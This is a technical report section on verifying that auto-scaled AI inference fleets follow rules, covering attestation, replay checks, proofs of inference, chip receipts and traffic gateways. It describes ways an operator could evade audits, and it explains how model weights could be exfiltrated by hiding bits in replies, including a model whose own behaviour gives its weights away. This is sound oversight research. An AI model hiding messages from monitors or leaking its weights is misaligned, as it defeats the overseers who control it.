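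### Sandboxes for agents

An agent that runs a two-second calculation in a new confidential virtual machine would wait about 9.5 seconds for the machine to boot and be attested. If it ran twenty such calculations one after another, it would spend more than three minutes waiting. The AMD server in Sabanic and colleagues' tests could also run only 509 confidential virtual machines at a time, because it had no encryption keys for more.

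An operator can avoid both problems by starting each sandbox from a template inside a virtual machine that has already attested. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that similarly isolates agents within confidential virtual machines. The auditor then gets one hardware report for the software that creates the sandboxes and relies on that software to record what each sandbox could reach. Relying on it is reasonable if a reviewer has confirmed that the software can give sandboxes access only to permitted tools and networks.

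The party that runs the model often doesn't run the sandbox. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four large vendors and finds that OpenAI supplies an isolated environment, while Anthropic's computer-use tool and Amazon's Bedrock service leave that to the customer. Attesting the model replica would give the auditor no evidence about a customer's sandbox, so if the rule covers tools, the auditor needs evidence from the customer too.

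### Copying an instance from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of an instance's memory, from which a platform can restore many identical instances without booting each one. Amazon's Lambda starts functions this way, according to *SnapShare* (2026). Sabanic and colleagues write that ordinary snapshots are impractical for confidential virtual machines because the host cannot read the encrypted memory. Approved software inside the virtual machine could still save and restore its own state.

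The original's attestation describes what it loaded at launch. It doesn't cover changes made between launch and the snapshot, which every copy inherits. If someone switched off the classifier in a running replica and then took a snapshot, ninety copies would start with the classifier off but still have the original's valid report.

Hashing the snapshot would let an auditor detect changes to it, but the auditor would still need to know whether its contents were acceptable. *SnapShare* compares each 4-kilobyte page with files that the provider has approved. On average, matches covered about 70% of the non-empty content in full snapshots, but only about half of what functions used during a cold start. The unmatched content includes memory that programs wrote while running, which may have no approved original.

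Copies also inherit the original's secrets. If the original had already created its private key, every copy can sign as the same instance, so the auditor can no longer count them. Software should therefore take the snapshot before it creates keys or receives user data, and each copy should create its own key and attest again. Reducio enforces part of this by forbidding further copies once a function starts handling user data.

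### Keeping warm instances in reserve

A replica that attests at 09:00 and waits in a warm pool until 14:00 has a five-hour-old report when it starts work. The report still shows what the replica loaded, but not what happened to it while it waited. Asking for a new report at 14:00 helps only if the measurements include changes made after the first report.

Some warm instances attest before they are assigned a model. Kim and colleagues start the model server in each container in advance, then assign a model when a request arrives. An attestation made before the assignment can't cover the weights or the classifier settings. The container should add both to its runtime measurements after the assignment, and the key service should wait for a second attestation report before it releases the key to the weights.

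Servers in their system also share compiled code. The first to start a model stores the code and the others reuse it, which saves about 27 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model. Anyone who could alter that stored code could change what the GPU computes, even if the weights and image had the right hashes. The auditor can't check the code by recompiling the model and comparing hashes, because Kim and colleagues found that two servers' files differed in a few bytes that recorded timings. Instead, each server could accept compiled code only if an attested instance has signed it.

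### Caching keys and accepting old reports

An operator can avoid repeated requests to the key service by keeping the key to the weights on each machine after the service first releases it. If each of the 200 machines running the example fleet's burst replicas kept the key, the service would record 200 releases instead of 9,000. The other 8,800 replicas would start without a new check, and the auditor would lose the best independent count of starts. Withdrawing approval from a faulty image would also have no effect on a machine that already held the key.

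Accepting old reports has similar effects. Suppose the checking service's verdict is valid for an hour. If the service withdraws approval for an image at 14:00, an instance with a verdict from 13:59 can keep receiving keys or requests until 14:59. If the verdict does not name one instance's public key, other instances can present it too. Six ten-minute replicas could then run one after another on a single verdict, even if only the first had attested.

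Caching the chip maker's certificates is much safer, because the service can still verify a fresh report against them. The service also needs an up-to-date list of revoked certificates, or it will accept reports from chips whose keys the maker no longer trusts.

### How often to check again

All these measures apply when an instance starts work. *CASU* (2022), a paper on small embedded devices, points out that attestation does not show what happens between checks. An intruder can change the software after one check and restore it before the next, which engineers call the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

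Suppose the auditor checks an instance every T minutes, and someone changes its settings for d minutes, where d is less than T. If the change begins without knowledge of the schedule, the wait until the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T minutes. The check sees the change if that wait is shorter than d. The probability is therefore

P(seen) = d ÷ T

Hourly checks have a 5% chance of detecting a three-minute change. If the operator makes such a change once a day for 30 days, at times unrelated to the schedule, the chance of detecting at least one rises to 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Checks always detect a change that lasts at least as long as the interval between them.

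The formula fails if the operator can predict the checks. As with snapshots of the whole fleet, the auditor can prevent this by making a check equally likely at every moment. If the average gap is still T, the chance of detection becomes 1 − e^(−d/T). For the three-minute change this is 4.9%, only slightly lower than before, but for a change that lasts an hour it is now only 63%.

Burst replicas are harder to check this way. Hourly checks would miss about five in six replicas that run for ten minutes, as hourly snapshots would. Checking every running replica once a minute would cover almost all of them, but the service would have to handle about 18 reports a second.

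*ERASMUS* (2017) separates how often a device measures itself from how often the auditor collects the results. The auditor can miss a change that is made and undone between two measurements, and it learns of a recorded change only at the next collection. If a short-lived instance shuts down before collection, any measurements stored only in its memory are lost.

More frequent checks eventually take too much processor time. In an example in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020), a device would need to spend almost 80% of its processor time on checks to guarantee that it caught every temporary change. A better approach is to record that a change happened. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) describes RATA, in which hardware records the time of the last change to a device's program memory where no software can alter it. The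 auditor compares that time with the last authorized update. Restoring the old program counts as another change, so an intruder can't hide a change that way.

RATA is for small devices with simple memory. The runtime registers in a confidential virtual machine offer something similar, because software can add to them but not erase them. However, they record only the changes that the approved software reports, so an intruder who bypasses that software leaves no entry. If every change to the settings has to pass through the approved software, one report at the end of a replica's life can reveal a three-minute change that hourly checks would probably miss.

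### When the attestation service is down

If every new replica needs approval, an outage of the checking service stops the fleet from growing. A joint check may depend on three services, run by the operator, Intel and Nvidia. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the joint check will be unavailable for about 26 hours a year.

Suppose the service fails at 14:00 for half an hour, just as the example fleet needs 150 more replicas. If the operator refuses to start unchecked replicas, the 1,000 long-running ones handle 4.6 requests each instead of the target of four. Users get slower answers, and any replica that crashes stays down until the service returns, but the evidence remains complete. The operator can reduce the disruption by keeping some attested replicas in reserve or by letting already attested burst replicas run longer than usual.

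If the operator allows unchecked replicas, users may notice nothing, but about 190 replicas would start without approval in that half hour if starts were spread evenly over the day. That is more than twice the number that broke the rule in the example. An operator that cuts corners would have a reason to welcome outages at peak load, and one that wanted to hide something could cause them by blocking the connection to the auditor's service. The service should therefore keep its own record of when it was available, so the auditor can detect false claims of an outage.

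Unchecked replicas also need a way to read the weights without the key service. An emergency copy of the key would provide one, but the operator could also use it outside emergencies. Once such a copy existed, a replica's ability to read the weights would no longer prove that it had passed attestation.

The operator could run a second key service at another site under independent control. Alternatively, approved replicas that are already running could use cached certificates to check new replicas' hardware reports, then pass on the key and record each release. New replicas would then still be checked and counted during an outage, though possibly without the chip makers' latest list of withdrawn certificates.

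Where even a short loss of capacity could harm people, as in an emergency call centre, a rule might let up to a fixed number of replicas start unchecked. Each replica should still produce a hardware report and send it to an outside log before it serves anyone. The report could include the latest value signed by the log's witness to show that it is recent. The auditor could then check the reports the next morning. If the measurements covered the replicas' settings, this check would reveal that, say, ninety replicas had run with the classifier off, but only after they had served users.

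## Checking outputs after the instance is gone

If the operator saved a replica's prompts and replies, an auditor can check them months later, even if nobody attested the replica. In this check, which engineers call replay, the auditor runs the prompts and replies through a trusted copy of the approved model to see whether it would have produced the same text.

The example fleet's ninety replicas used the approved weights, so replaying the model's replies would reveal nothing wrong. To see what replay can catch, suppose for now that the replicas had their classifier on but ran a 4-bit copy of the model to save computing time, when the rule required the 16-bit original.

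### How replay works

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server then draws a token at random, favouring those with high logits. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The random numbers are generated from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce them.

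Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seed to make replies checkable. Most current servers add random noise to each logit and pick the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the highest ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise produced by the seed. The auditor then works through a saved reply as follows:

1. Feed the whole prompt and reply into the trusted copy, which gives the logits for every position in one pass.
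2. Recreate the noise from the seed.
3. At each position, find the token with the highest total and subtract the total of the token in the saved reply.
4. Cap very large differences, average them over many tokens, and compare the average with a threshold.

Suppose at one position the trusted copy gives "safe" a total of 7.31, "secure" 7.30 and "blue" 4.10. If the saved reply has "safe", the difference is zero. If it has "secure", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A difference of 3.21, for "blue", needs another explanation, such as a different model. The auditor sets the threshold by scoring replies from honest runs on trusted hardware.

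In these tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest typically had only two or three plausible alternatives. Karvonen and colleagues could tell 4-bit copies from the original within 300 output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. This means a batch of tokens from the 4-bit copy would show a larger mismatch than one from the original more than 99.9% of the time.

A burst replica answers about 240 requests in the ten minutes it runs. An auditor who draws 300 replicas from the committed list and replays 300 tokens from each has to process only 90,000 tokens. Replaying a few thousand tokens per replica would still take little compute and would reduce false alarms. Processing a finished reply is also three to five times faster than generating one, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

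The operator must not be free to choose the seed after the answer is produced, because it could try many seeds until one fit a one-word answer from the wrong model. This would be practically impossible for a 300-token reply. To prevent it, the server could derive each seed from the request's serial number and a secret value that the operator committed to that morning.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

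An operator can make replay more sensitive by also saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the logits. These are far too large to keep in full, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them into fingerprints with a random projection, which mixes many numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between them. With these fingerprints, two output tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization.

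Fingerprinting methods typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token. If replies in the example fleet averaged 300 tokens, the fingerprints would take up 55 to 220 gigabytes a day, compared with about 370 gigabytes for the text of the requests.

Fingerprints show that the approved model processed a text, but the auditor still needs the seed to check that the model wrote it. An operator could write any text it liked, run the approved model over that text afterwards, and save valid fingerprints.

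### Replaying the classifier

An auditor can test for a missing classifier by running the approved classifier over the saved prompts and replies. If it blocks a reply that a user received, the classifier was probably off or broken on the replica that sent the reply.

How well the test works depends on how often the classifier blocks requests. If it blocks one in a thousand, a burst replica with 240 requests has about a 21% chance of containing at least one reply that the classifier would have blocked. A sample of 300 replicas would then reveal the violation about 44% of the time, compared with 93% if the auditor could recognize every bad replica. Running the classifier over the whole day's requests should find about 22 such replies from the ninety bad replicas, and would take roughly as much compute as running it the first time.

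The operator could make the test much stronger by logging the classifier's numerical score for every request. The careless operator's ninety replicas would have no scores. An operator couldn't fake the correct scores without running the classifier, and if a witness signs the log every minute, the operator would have to run it almost immediately. The operator could still ignore the classifier's output, but then the saved replies would contradict the scores.

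### Detecting weights hidden in replies

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses replay to detect theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies, for example by choosing between two equally natural words to signal a 0 or a 1. The text can look normal to readers and to software that searches for odd phrasing. But with a fixed seed, the model would nearly always choose one particular word, so hidden messages cause mismatches on replay.

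An attacker who wants to stay below the detection threshold can use only the few positions where rounding makes more than one token plausible. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this restriction limited the attacker to less than 0.5% of the information they could otherwise have sent. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

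Rinberg and colleagues put the checks on a separate server with its own hardware and software, so the main service doesn't have to slow down. This arrangement would also suit an audit, because the operator is unlikely to hand over its weights, but the auditor could control a verification server in the operator's building and take away only the results. Rinberg and colleagues note that their scheme would not stop a model whose intended behaviour includes giving away its own weights, since replay would reproduce those replies perfectly.

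### Why auto-scaling makes replay harder

Replay is complicated because the same model and seed don't always give the same reply. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A large model does billions of such additions per token. Most of the differences are harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything written after that token may differ too.

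Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that replies vary in practice even at temperature zero, when the server always picks the token with the highest logit. The lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, a result that Karvonen and colleagues cite.

Auto-scaling changes several of the conditions that affect rounding:

- *Batch contents.* A server processes several requests together, and the batch size influences the order of additions. In the example fleet, the average batch shrinks from 4.6 requests to four when 150 replicas join at 14:00. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, other requests in the batch can even affect which parts a token uses.
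- *Chip type.* Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, report that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs. An autoscaler that rents extra machines at a peak may get whatever chips are free.
- *The split across chips.* A model divided over eight chips adds up partial results in a different order from the same model on four.

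The auditor doesn't have to recreate every batch, because it can accept small mismatches. But the more conditions it has to allow for, the harder it is to detect cheating. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of Nvidia chip, the A100 and the H200, they found it hard to detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one model. Detection was much better when the operator and auditor both used H200s. If the log includes each replica's chip type, an auditor can compare each reply with honest runs on the same type and avoid most of this loss in detection.

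### What to record and how far deterministic software helps

For each reply, the operator should keep enough to rebuild the conditions that matter.

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact tokens of the prompt and reply, including the system prompt, hidden reasoning and tool results | The trusted copy reads a different text, so its logits differ |
| Hashes of the weights and adapters, and the number format | The auditor may replay the wrong version |
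| Seed | The auditor can't reproduce the random choices |
| Temperature, penalties and limits on which tokens the server may draw | An honest token may look impossible |
| Versions of the server software and drivers | Rounding may differ for no visible reason |
| Chip type and split across chips | The auditor has to allow for more noise |
| Batch size and contents | An exact match may be impossible with ordinary software |
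| Replica ID | The auditor can't group mismatches by replica |

Most of these stay the same for a replica's whole life and can go in its start record. The tokens, seed and sampling settings change with each request. Storing an eight-byte seed for each of the fleet's 37 million daily requests takes only about 300 megabytes a day.

Deterministic software removes the batch problem. Thinking Machines Lab wrote "batch-invariant" versions of the main calculations, which give a request the same result whatever else is in the batch. If the model, software and chip are also the same, the auditor can rerun the request once and require an exact match. Numerical noise then cannot hide cheating, and the operator no longer needs to record the batches.

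As of 2026, deterministic software works well on a fixed type of chip. Differences between chip types are still a research problem, which Cooper and colleagues are trying to solve with less slowdown. An operator with a mixed fleet could run deterministic software on each type and let the auditor keep one trusted machine of every type. It would also have to keep the software on at peak load, when speed matters most.

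### False alarms

A test with a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. If it wrongly flags one honest reply in 10,000, an auditor who checks ten million honest replies gets 1,000 false alarms. Investigating them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours. The example fleet produces 37 million replies a day, so checking all of them would give about 3,700 false alarms daily.

How researchers state a test's false-alarm rate matters. Rinberg and colleagues give theirs as below 1 in 100 in the abstract, but as 1 in 10,000 in their list of contributions. If these rates applied to whole replies, ten million honest replies would cause up to 100,000 false alarms at the first rate and 1,000 at the second. Whether a rate applies to replies or tokens also matters. If a test wrongly flags one token in 10,000, about 3% of honest 300-token replies will contain at least one flagged token.

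The share of alarms that are real depends on how common violations are. If the ninety replicas ran a 4-bit copy, ten million randomly chosen replies would include about 5,900 from them. Even if the test caught every one, its 1,000 false alarms would make up about 15% of all alarms. If only one burst replica had broken the rule, the auditor would find about 65 bad replies along with the same 1,000 false alarms.

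After an alarm, checking other replies from the same replica is better than replaying the same reply, because the same rounding difference can cause the same alarm again. An honest burst replica with 240 replies should cause 0.024 false alarms on average. If false alarms are independent, about two or three honest burst replicas a day would have at least two alarms, but one with at least three would appear only about once in 50 days. A replica that ran the wrong model should cause far more alarms. The number of alarms needed to flag a replica has to grow with its number of replies, because an honest replica that runs all day answers about 35,000 requests and should cause three or four false alarms.

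The weakest assumption in this calculation is that false alarms on different replicas are independent. A new driver could affect every replica on a group of machines and produce a cluster of alarms that looks like a violation. The auditor should therefore compare flagged replicas with others on the same chips and software before accusing the operator.

### Proving a small share of the work

Ordinary replay requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed. An auditor with legal powers may get them, but a customer of a commercial service won't. Some researchers therefore propose that the operator prove it did the work correctly, and they reduce the computation needed by checking only part of the work.

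*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator puts the intermediate results of a computation into a Merkle tree and reveals only those along a few randomly chosen paths. The verifier can recompute those steps without repeating the rest. On two models, including one with 7 billion parameters, the method cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Like other spot checks, it can miss a deviation confined to a few steps.

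*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) samples requests instead. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and later requires proofs for them. While serving each request, the operator commits to the logits behind every token it generates. For an audited request, it proves how far these logits are from those of a full-precision reference run on the same tokens. Rounding produces a stable pattern of small distances, a different model shifts them, and lower precision spreads them out. Few requests need proofs, so the system reduced throughput by less than 1%.

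Guo and colleagues show that even a weak test can work with enough requests. Suppose it never flags an honest reply but recognizes only 1% of bad ones. If the operator cheats on 10% of requests, about 3,000 audited requests give a 95% chance of catching it:

N = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

IMMACULATE assumes that an operator who cheats to save money will do so on at least 10% of requests. The ninety replicas handle only 0.06% of requests, so the same test would need about 510,000 audited requests. IMMACULATE is therefore well suited to catching an operator who routinely cheats, but it would probably miss a mistake that lasts ten minutes. It also assumes that operators won't spend extra computing power on deception, but some who want to conceal something would.

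### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that can prove which model produced a response without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a provider that first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had already promised such a prototype, partly because developers want to know whether insiders have tampered with their models.

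The technique is a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was correct and that keeps chosen inputs secret. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, places it in a family that relies on hash functions. In outline, proofs in this family work as follows:

1. The provider computes the reply and lists the intermediate results, which must satisfy known equations.
2. It encodes the list so that changing even one result would change most of the encoded version.
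3. It commits to the encoded list with a hash tree, just as an operator commits to a log.
4. A hash of that commitment selects random positions, so the provider can't know in advance which ones it will have to reveal.
5. The verifier checks that the revealed values match the commitment and fit the equations.

The equations also require the weights used in the computation to match the provider's published commitment, while added random values keep the weights hidden. An operator can't fake a proof by running a cheaper model, because the results would not fit the equations for the committed weights.

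Anthropic's team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these figures for a single Nvidia H100:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
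| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Extra GPU time | About 72 times that of ordinary processing, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

The comparison is with vLLM reading the same text, which is faster than writing it. Proving is also faster when many requests are handled together, and Razzaq reports 111 tokens a second in batches of 24 but only 17 for a single request. That is still a large advance over an earlier system, VerInf, which needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

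The operator could not prove every request the example fleet served. At 37 million requests a day, it would need a new commitment about every ten and a half hours, and the proofs would fill nearly 700 terabytes daily. Proving a sample is realistic. One H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens each in about 47 minutes, and an auditor could check the proofs one after another in 85 minutes. The operator can also produce the proofs from saved requests after the replicas are gone.

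### Where proofs and ordinary arithmetic part ways

However, the current prototype would not work for those saved requests, because it proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. Ordinary servers use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point runs, none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. An honest operator that served users in the normal way would therefore fail an exact check. A looser check can accept such replies but gives weaker assurance.

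According to Infobae, the prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than real conversations use, and works only for mixture-of-experts models. The proof hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce could reveal something about the weights. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but according to Help Net Security there is no guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. An auditor would probably want an independent review of the code before relying on a proof in a dispute.

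In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to remove the mismatch by proving ordinary floating-point runs. The proof checks each calculation in a random sample separately, allowing for the rounding error of that single step, so errors don't build up through the model. In tests covering nearly four million calculations, the system never rejected an honest one.

At the default setting, however, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song, an independent researcher, produced a complete proof in 450 seconds, but for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which leaves much of the work needed for a large commercial model undone.

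A user can also check replies while receiving them. In *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, the user's computer verifies the server's calculations, and the server does no extra work. This could suit an auditor posing as a customer, but it only works while the server is running, so it can't test a replica that has already shut down.

### Tests from outside the service

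The simplest tests require only the ability to send requests, and they have already revealed problems. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models. Eleven gave replies whose statistical pattern did not fit the weights Meta had published. Providers may openly use a lower-precision number format or different sampling settings, so the mismatches don't prove cheating, but they do show that customers can't tell from a model's name alone exactly what they are getting.

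Bruckner's own test prompts models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own most frequent answers. He collected about 326,000 answers from 165 models for less than $35. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. In ten of 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model, the answers differed by more than his threshold for calling two models different.

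Such tests look for a difference across the whole service, so they are less likely to catch an operator that swaps the model only occasionally. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) addresses this case. It scores each reply by how unlikely the claimed model is to produce it, adjusts for the temperature the provider probably used, and counts the replies that still look unusual. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of replies, it detected the swapping at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but failed to detect it in one. Two older methods, including the one by Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect swapping at that rate once they allowed for the same honest variations.

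For the example fleet, 200 random requests spread over the day have an 11% chance of reaching any of the ninety replicas. Requests sent today also can't test a replica that ran in June. The scoring in *API-TAIL* could still help check old replies if the operator lost the seeds, because it needs only the text and a copy of the weights.

| Method | What the checker needs | Can it check a reply saved months ago? |
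|---|---|---|
| Replay with a seed | Weights, full prompt, reply and seed | Yes |
| IMMACULATE | Proofs for requests that the auditor sent | Only if the operator committed to the logits at the time |
| FlashProve | Model commitment, prompt, reply and proof | Yes, if the whole-number version wrote it |
| *API-TAIL* | Weights, prompts and replies | Probably, though nobody has tested it for this |
| One-word answers | Access to the service and to a trusted copy | No |

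### What a matching reply leaves open

All these methods check which model could have produced a piece of text. With the same weights, prompt, seed, chips and software, the reply is the same whether the data centre is permitted or forbidden, and whether the user is permitted or barred. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the recipients' nationalities by replaying every reply from June 13.

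Even the link between a reply and a replica is indirect. Song notes that a proof shows that the provider holds a valid computation, but not which GPU did the work. An operator could answer users with a forbidden model, run the approved model on the same prompts that evening, and save only the approved model's replies, which would match perfectly on replay. This costs more than serving the approved model to users, so an operator trying to save money has little reason to do it, but one determined to hide its activity might. If the operator must commit to each reply within a minute, it has less time to make the switch. An auditor can also ask some users for the replies they received.

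Replay can only check replies that the operator saved. If the operator ran a hundred hidden replicas and kept no record of their conversations, every saved reply could still match the approved model, so the auditor needs separate evidence that no replies are missing.

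## Evidence from chips, network links and enclosures

An operator can leave a conversation out of its records, but a chip still has to compute the reply and a cable has to carry it to the user. The example fleet starts and destroys thousands of replicas a day, but its 9,600 chips stay in place for years. Evidence taken directly from those chips and cables does not depend on the autoscaler's records, so it can cover replicas that the operator never listed.

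### Receipts signed beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG. It puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small secure computer that can monitor what enters and leaves the chip. The paper mostly covers agreements between states, but a company could use the same hardware to satisfy an auditor.

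For each job, the guarantee processor signs a receipt describing which data the chip processed and how. For a burst replica, the receipt could contain hashes of the weights, software, prompts and replies, along with the chip's ID, the start and end times and the amount of computation. The signing key stays inside the enclosure, so the operator can't sign receipts itself.

Guarantee processors can combine receipts to keep details private. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 units of computation to a result, a processor can check their receipts, sign a new one for 9 units, and then sign another showing only that the total is less than 10. An auditor who trusts the processors needs to see only the final receipt. The program that adds up the receipts has to track where each contribution came from, or it will count some work twice.

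Petrie and colleagues suggest adding up receipts to prove what an operator did not do. For one day of the example fleet, this could work as follows:

1. Each chip's receipts must cover all 24 hours without gaps or overlaps, including idle time.
2. A program checks every receipt against the rule.
3. It compares the chip IDs with the inventory to confirm that all 9,600 chips are present.
4. If everything passes, it signs one statement for the whole fleet.

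Petrie and colleagues expect a guarantee processor could confirm that a chip was idle or offline. This would cut the chip-hours that ordinary compute accounting leaves unexplained from 26,400 a day to nearly zero. The ninety replicas' 720 receipts, one per chip, would then show the approved weights but no trace of the classifier. If the classifier runs on other chips, the program would have to match each reply's hash with a receipt from those chips.

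A receipt covers only the computation. When a model searches a computer system for flaws, the chip does the same work whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. The chip can't detect a user's nationality either.

### Where to put the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare several places for the guarantee processor.

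| Place | What it could observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI chip | The chip's internal state | Needs the chip maker's help and years of preparation |
| In the network card | Data passing between machines, and possibly the chip's memory | Large cloud companies already have their own custom cards |
| In the server's management module | Power use, and possibly the chip's memory | It is off the main data path, so an attacker can feed it false readings more easily |

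They consider the network card a strong candidate for existing machines because operators can replace it without changing the AI chip. But in the example fleet, each replica runs on one machine, so its eight chips exchange most of their data without using the card. The card would also have to read the chips' memory. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential mode blocked outside devices from doing this, so an operator that already relied on attested GPUs could not simply add such a card.

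A stronger version makes the guarantee processor the only route into and out of the chip. The processor could then encrypt everything that leaves the chip and control which other chips can read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, for an H100, this encryption would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own for traffic to the wider network, about 3% for links to neighbouring chips, and about 11% for all traffic to its memory.

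### Checking where a chip is

An instance can start in another country within seconds, but moving a chip takes much longer. If every receipt identifies its chip, the auditor can check the location of 9,600 chips a few times a day instead of locating each replica as it starts.

Inspectors can verify where chips are by counting them in a data centre and installing cameras to check that none are removed. For remote checks, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, considers methods based on delay the most promising. They work like CACTEE's timing checks on virtual machines, except that the chip signs each reply, so the auditor knows which chip answered.

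The chip could also start the exchange itself and report to the auditor only that it is in a permitted area. Petrie and colleagues expect the precision to be roughly country-level, and much better if the server is nearby.

A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, so a chip in its permitted place can fail the test. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, which describes a small feasibility exercise, identifies frequent false positives as a potential problem. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest answer should help, because congestion varies. Key theft is a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location, for example by having another computer answer from the permitted place.

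Nvidia's patent *Remote attestation of device location* (Ramakrishnan, 2024) describes a device that gets its coordinates from a positioning circuit and contains a cryptographic processor, so that others can verify where it is. The patent is not evidence that Nvidia sells chips with this feature.

### A gateway that fingerprints all traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. Every reply to a user has to pass through it, however briefly the replica that wrote it existed. It is an elaborate kind of network tap, and the full procedure has six steps:

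1. The gateway captures each packet of data after the data centre has removed the encryption used on the internet. If the data centre uses another layer of encryption internally, the gateway captures the encrypted data and the operator keeps the keys.
2. It overwrites header fields that the sender could otherwise fill in freely, such as port numbers, because an operator could hide information there. A table of the original values ensures that replies still reach the right user. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.
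3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the auditor, over a separate fibre.
4. The operator stores the data behind every hash.
5. Weeks or months later, the auditor picks a hash and the operator has to supply the matching data.
6. A separate facility runs the recorded prompts through the declared model, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hash.

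Suppose the gateway hashes packets in groups of 150, each packet contains one token, and two consecutive replies have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. The operator therefore needs an index showing which replies each hash covers. Larger groups produce fewer hashes but more work for each challenge. With one hash a month, the auditor would have to replay a month of traffic to check it.

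This prevents a deception that ordinary replay misses. An operator can't answer users with a forbidden model and later save the approved model's replies instead, because the auditor already holds hashes of what the users received. The record would also include the ninety replicas' replies, even if the operator had deleted those replicas from every list. But the traffic wouldn't show directly that the classifier was off, so the auditor would still have to run it on the stored text.

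The gateway also can't stop hidden work inside the data centre, though it does make the results hard to send out. Taps on the links between chips could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues note that tapping all the links would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of it built into the same package as the chips. To keep the margin of error small, an auditor might need one device per chip, or 9,600 in the example fleet.

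Limiting the capacity of the links is simpler. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still send text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. The limit requires physical access and monitoring, but the auditor doesn't need to see any code. It would not help detect or prevent a model being run without its classifier.

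### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

The gateway handles both the operator's secrets and the auditor's evidence. A device supplied entirely by the auditor might leak conversations, and one supplied entirely by the operator might skip packets. The two parties could try to build one processor that both trust, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey concluding that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker.

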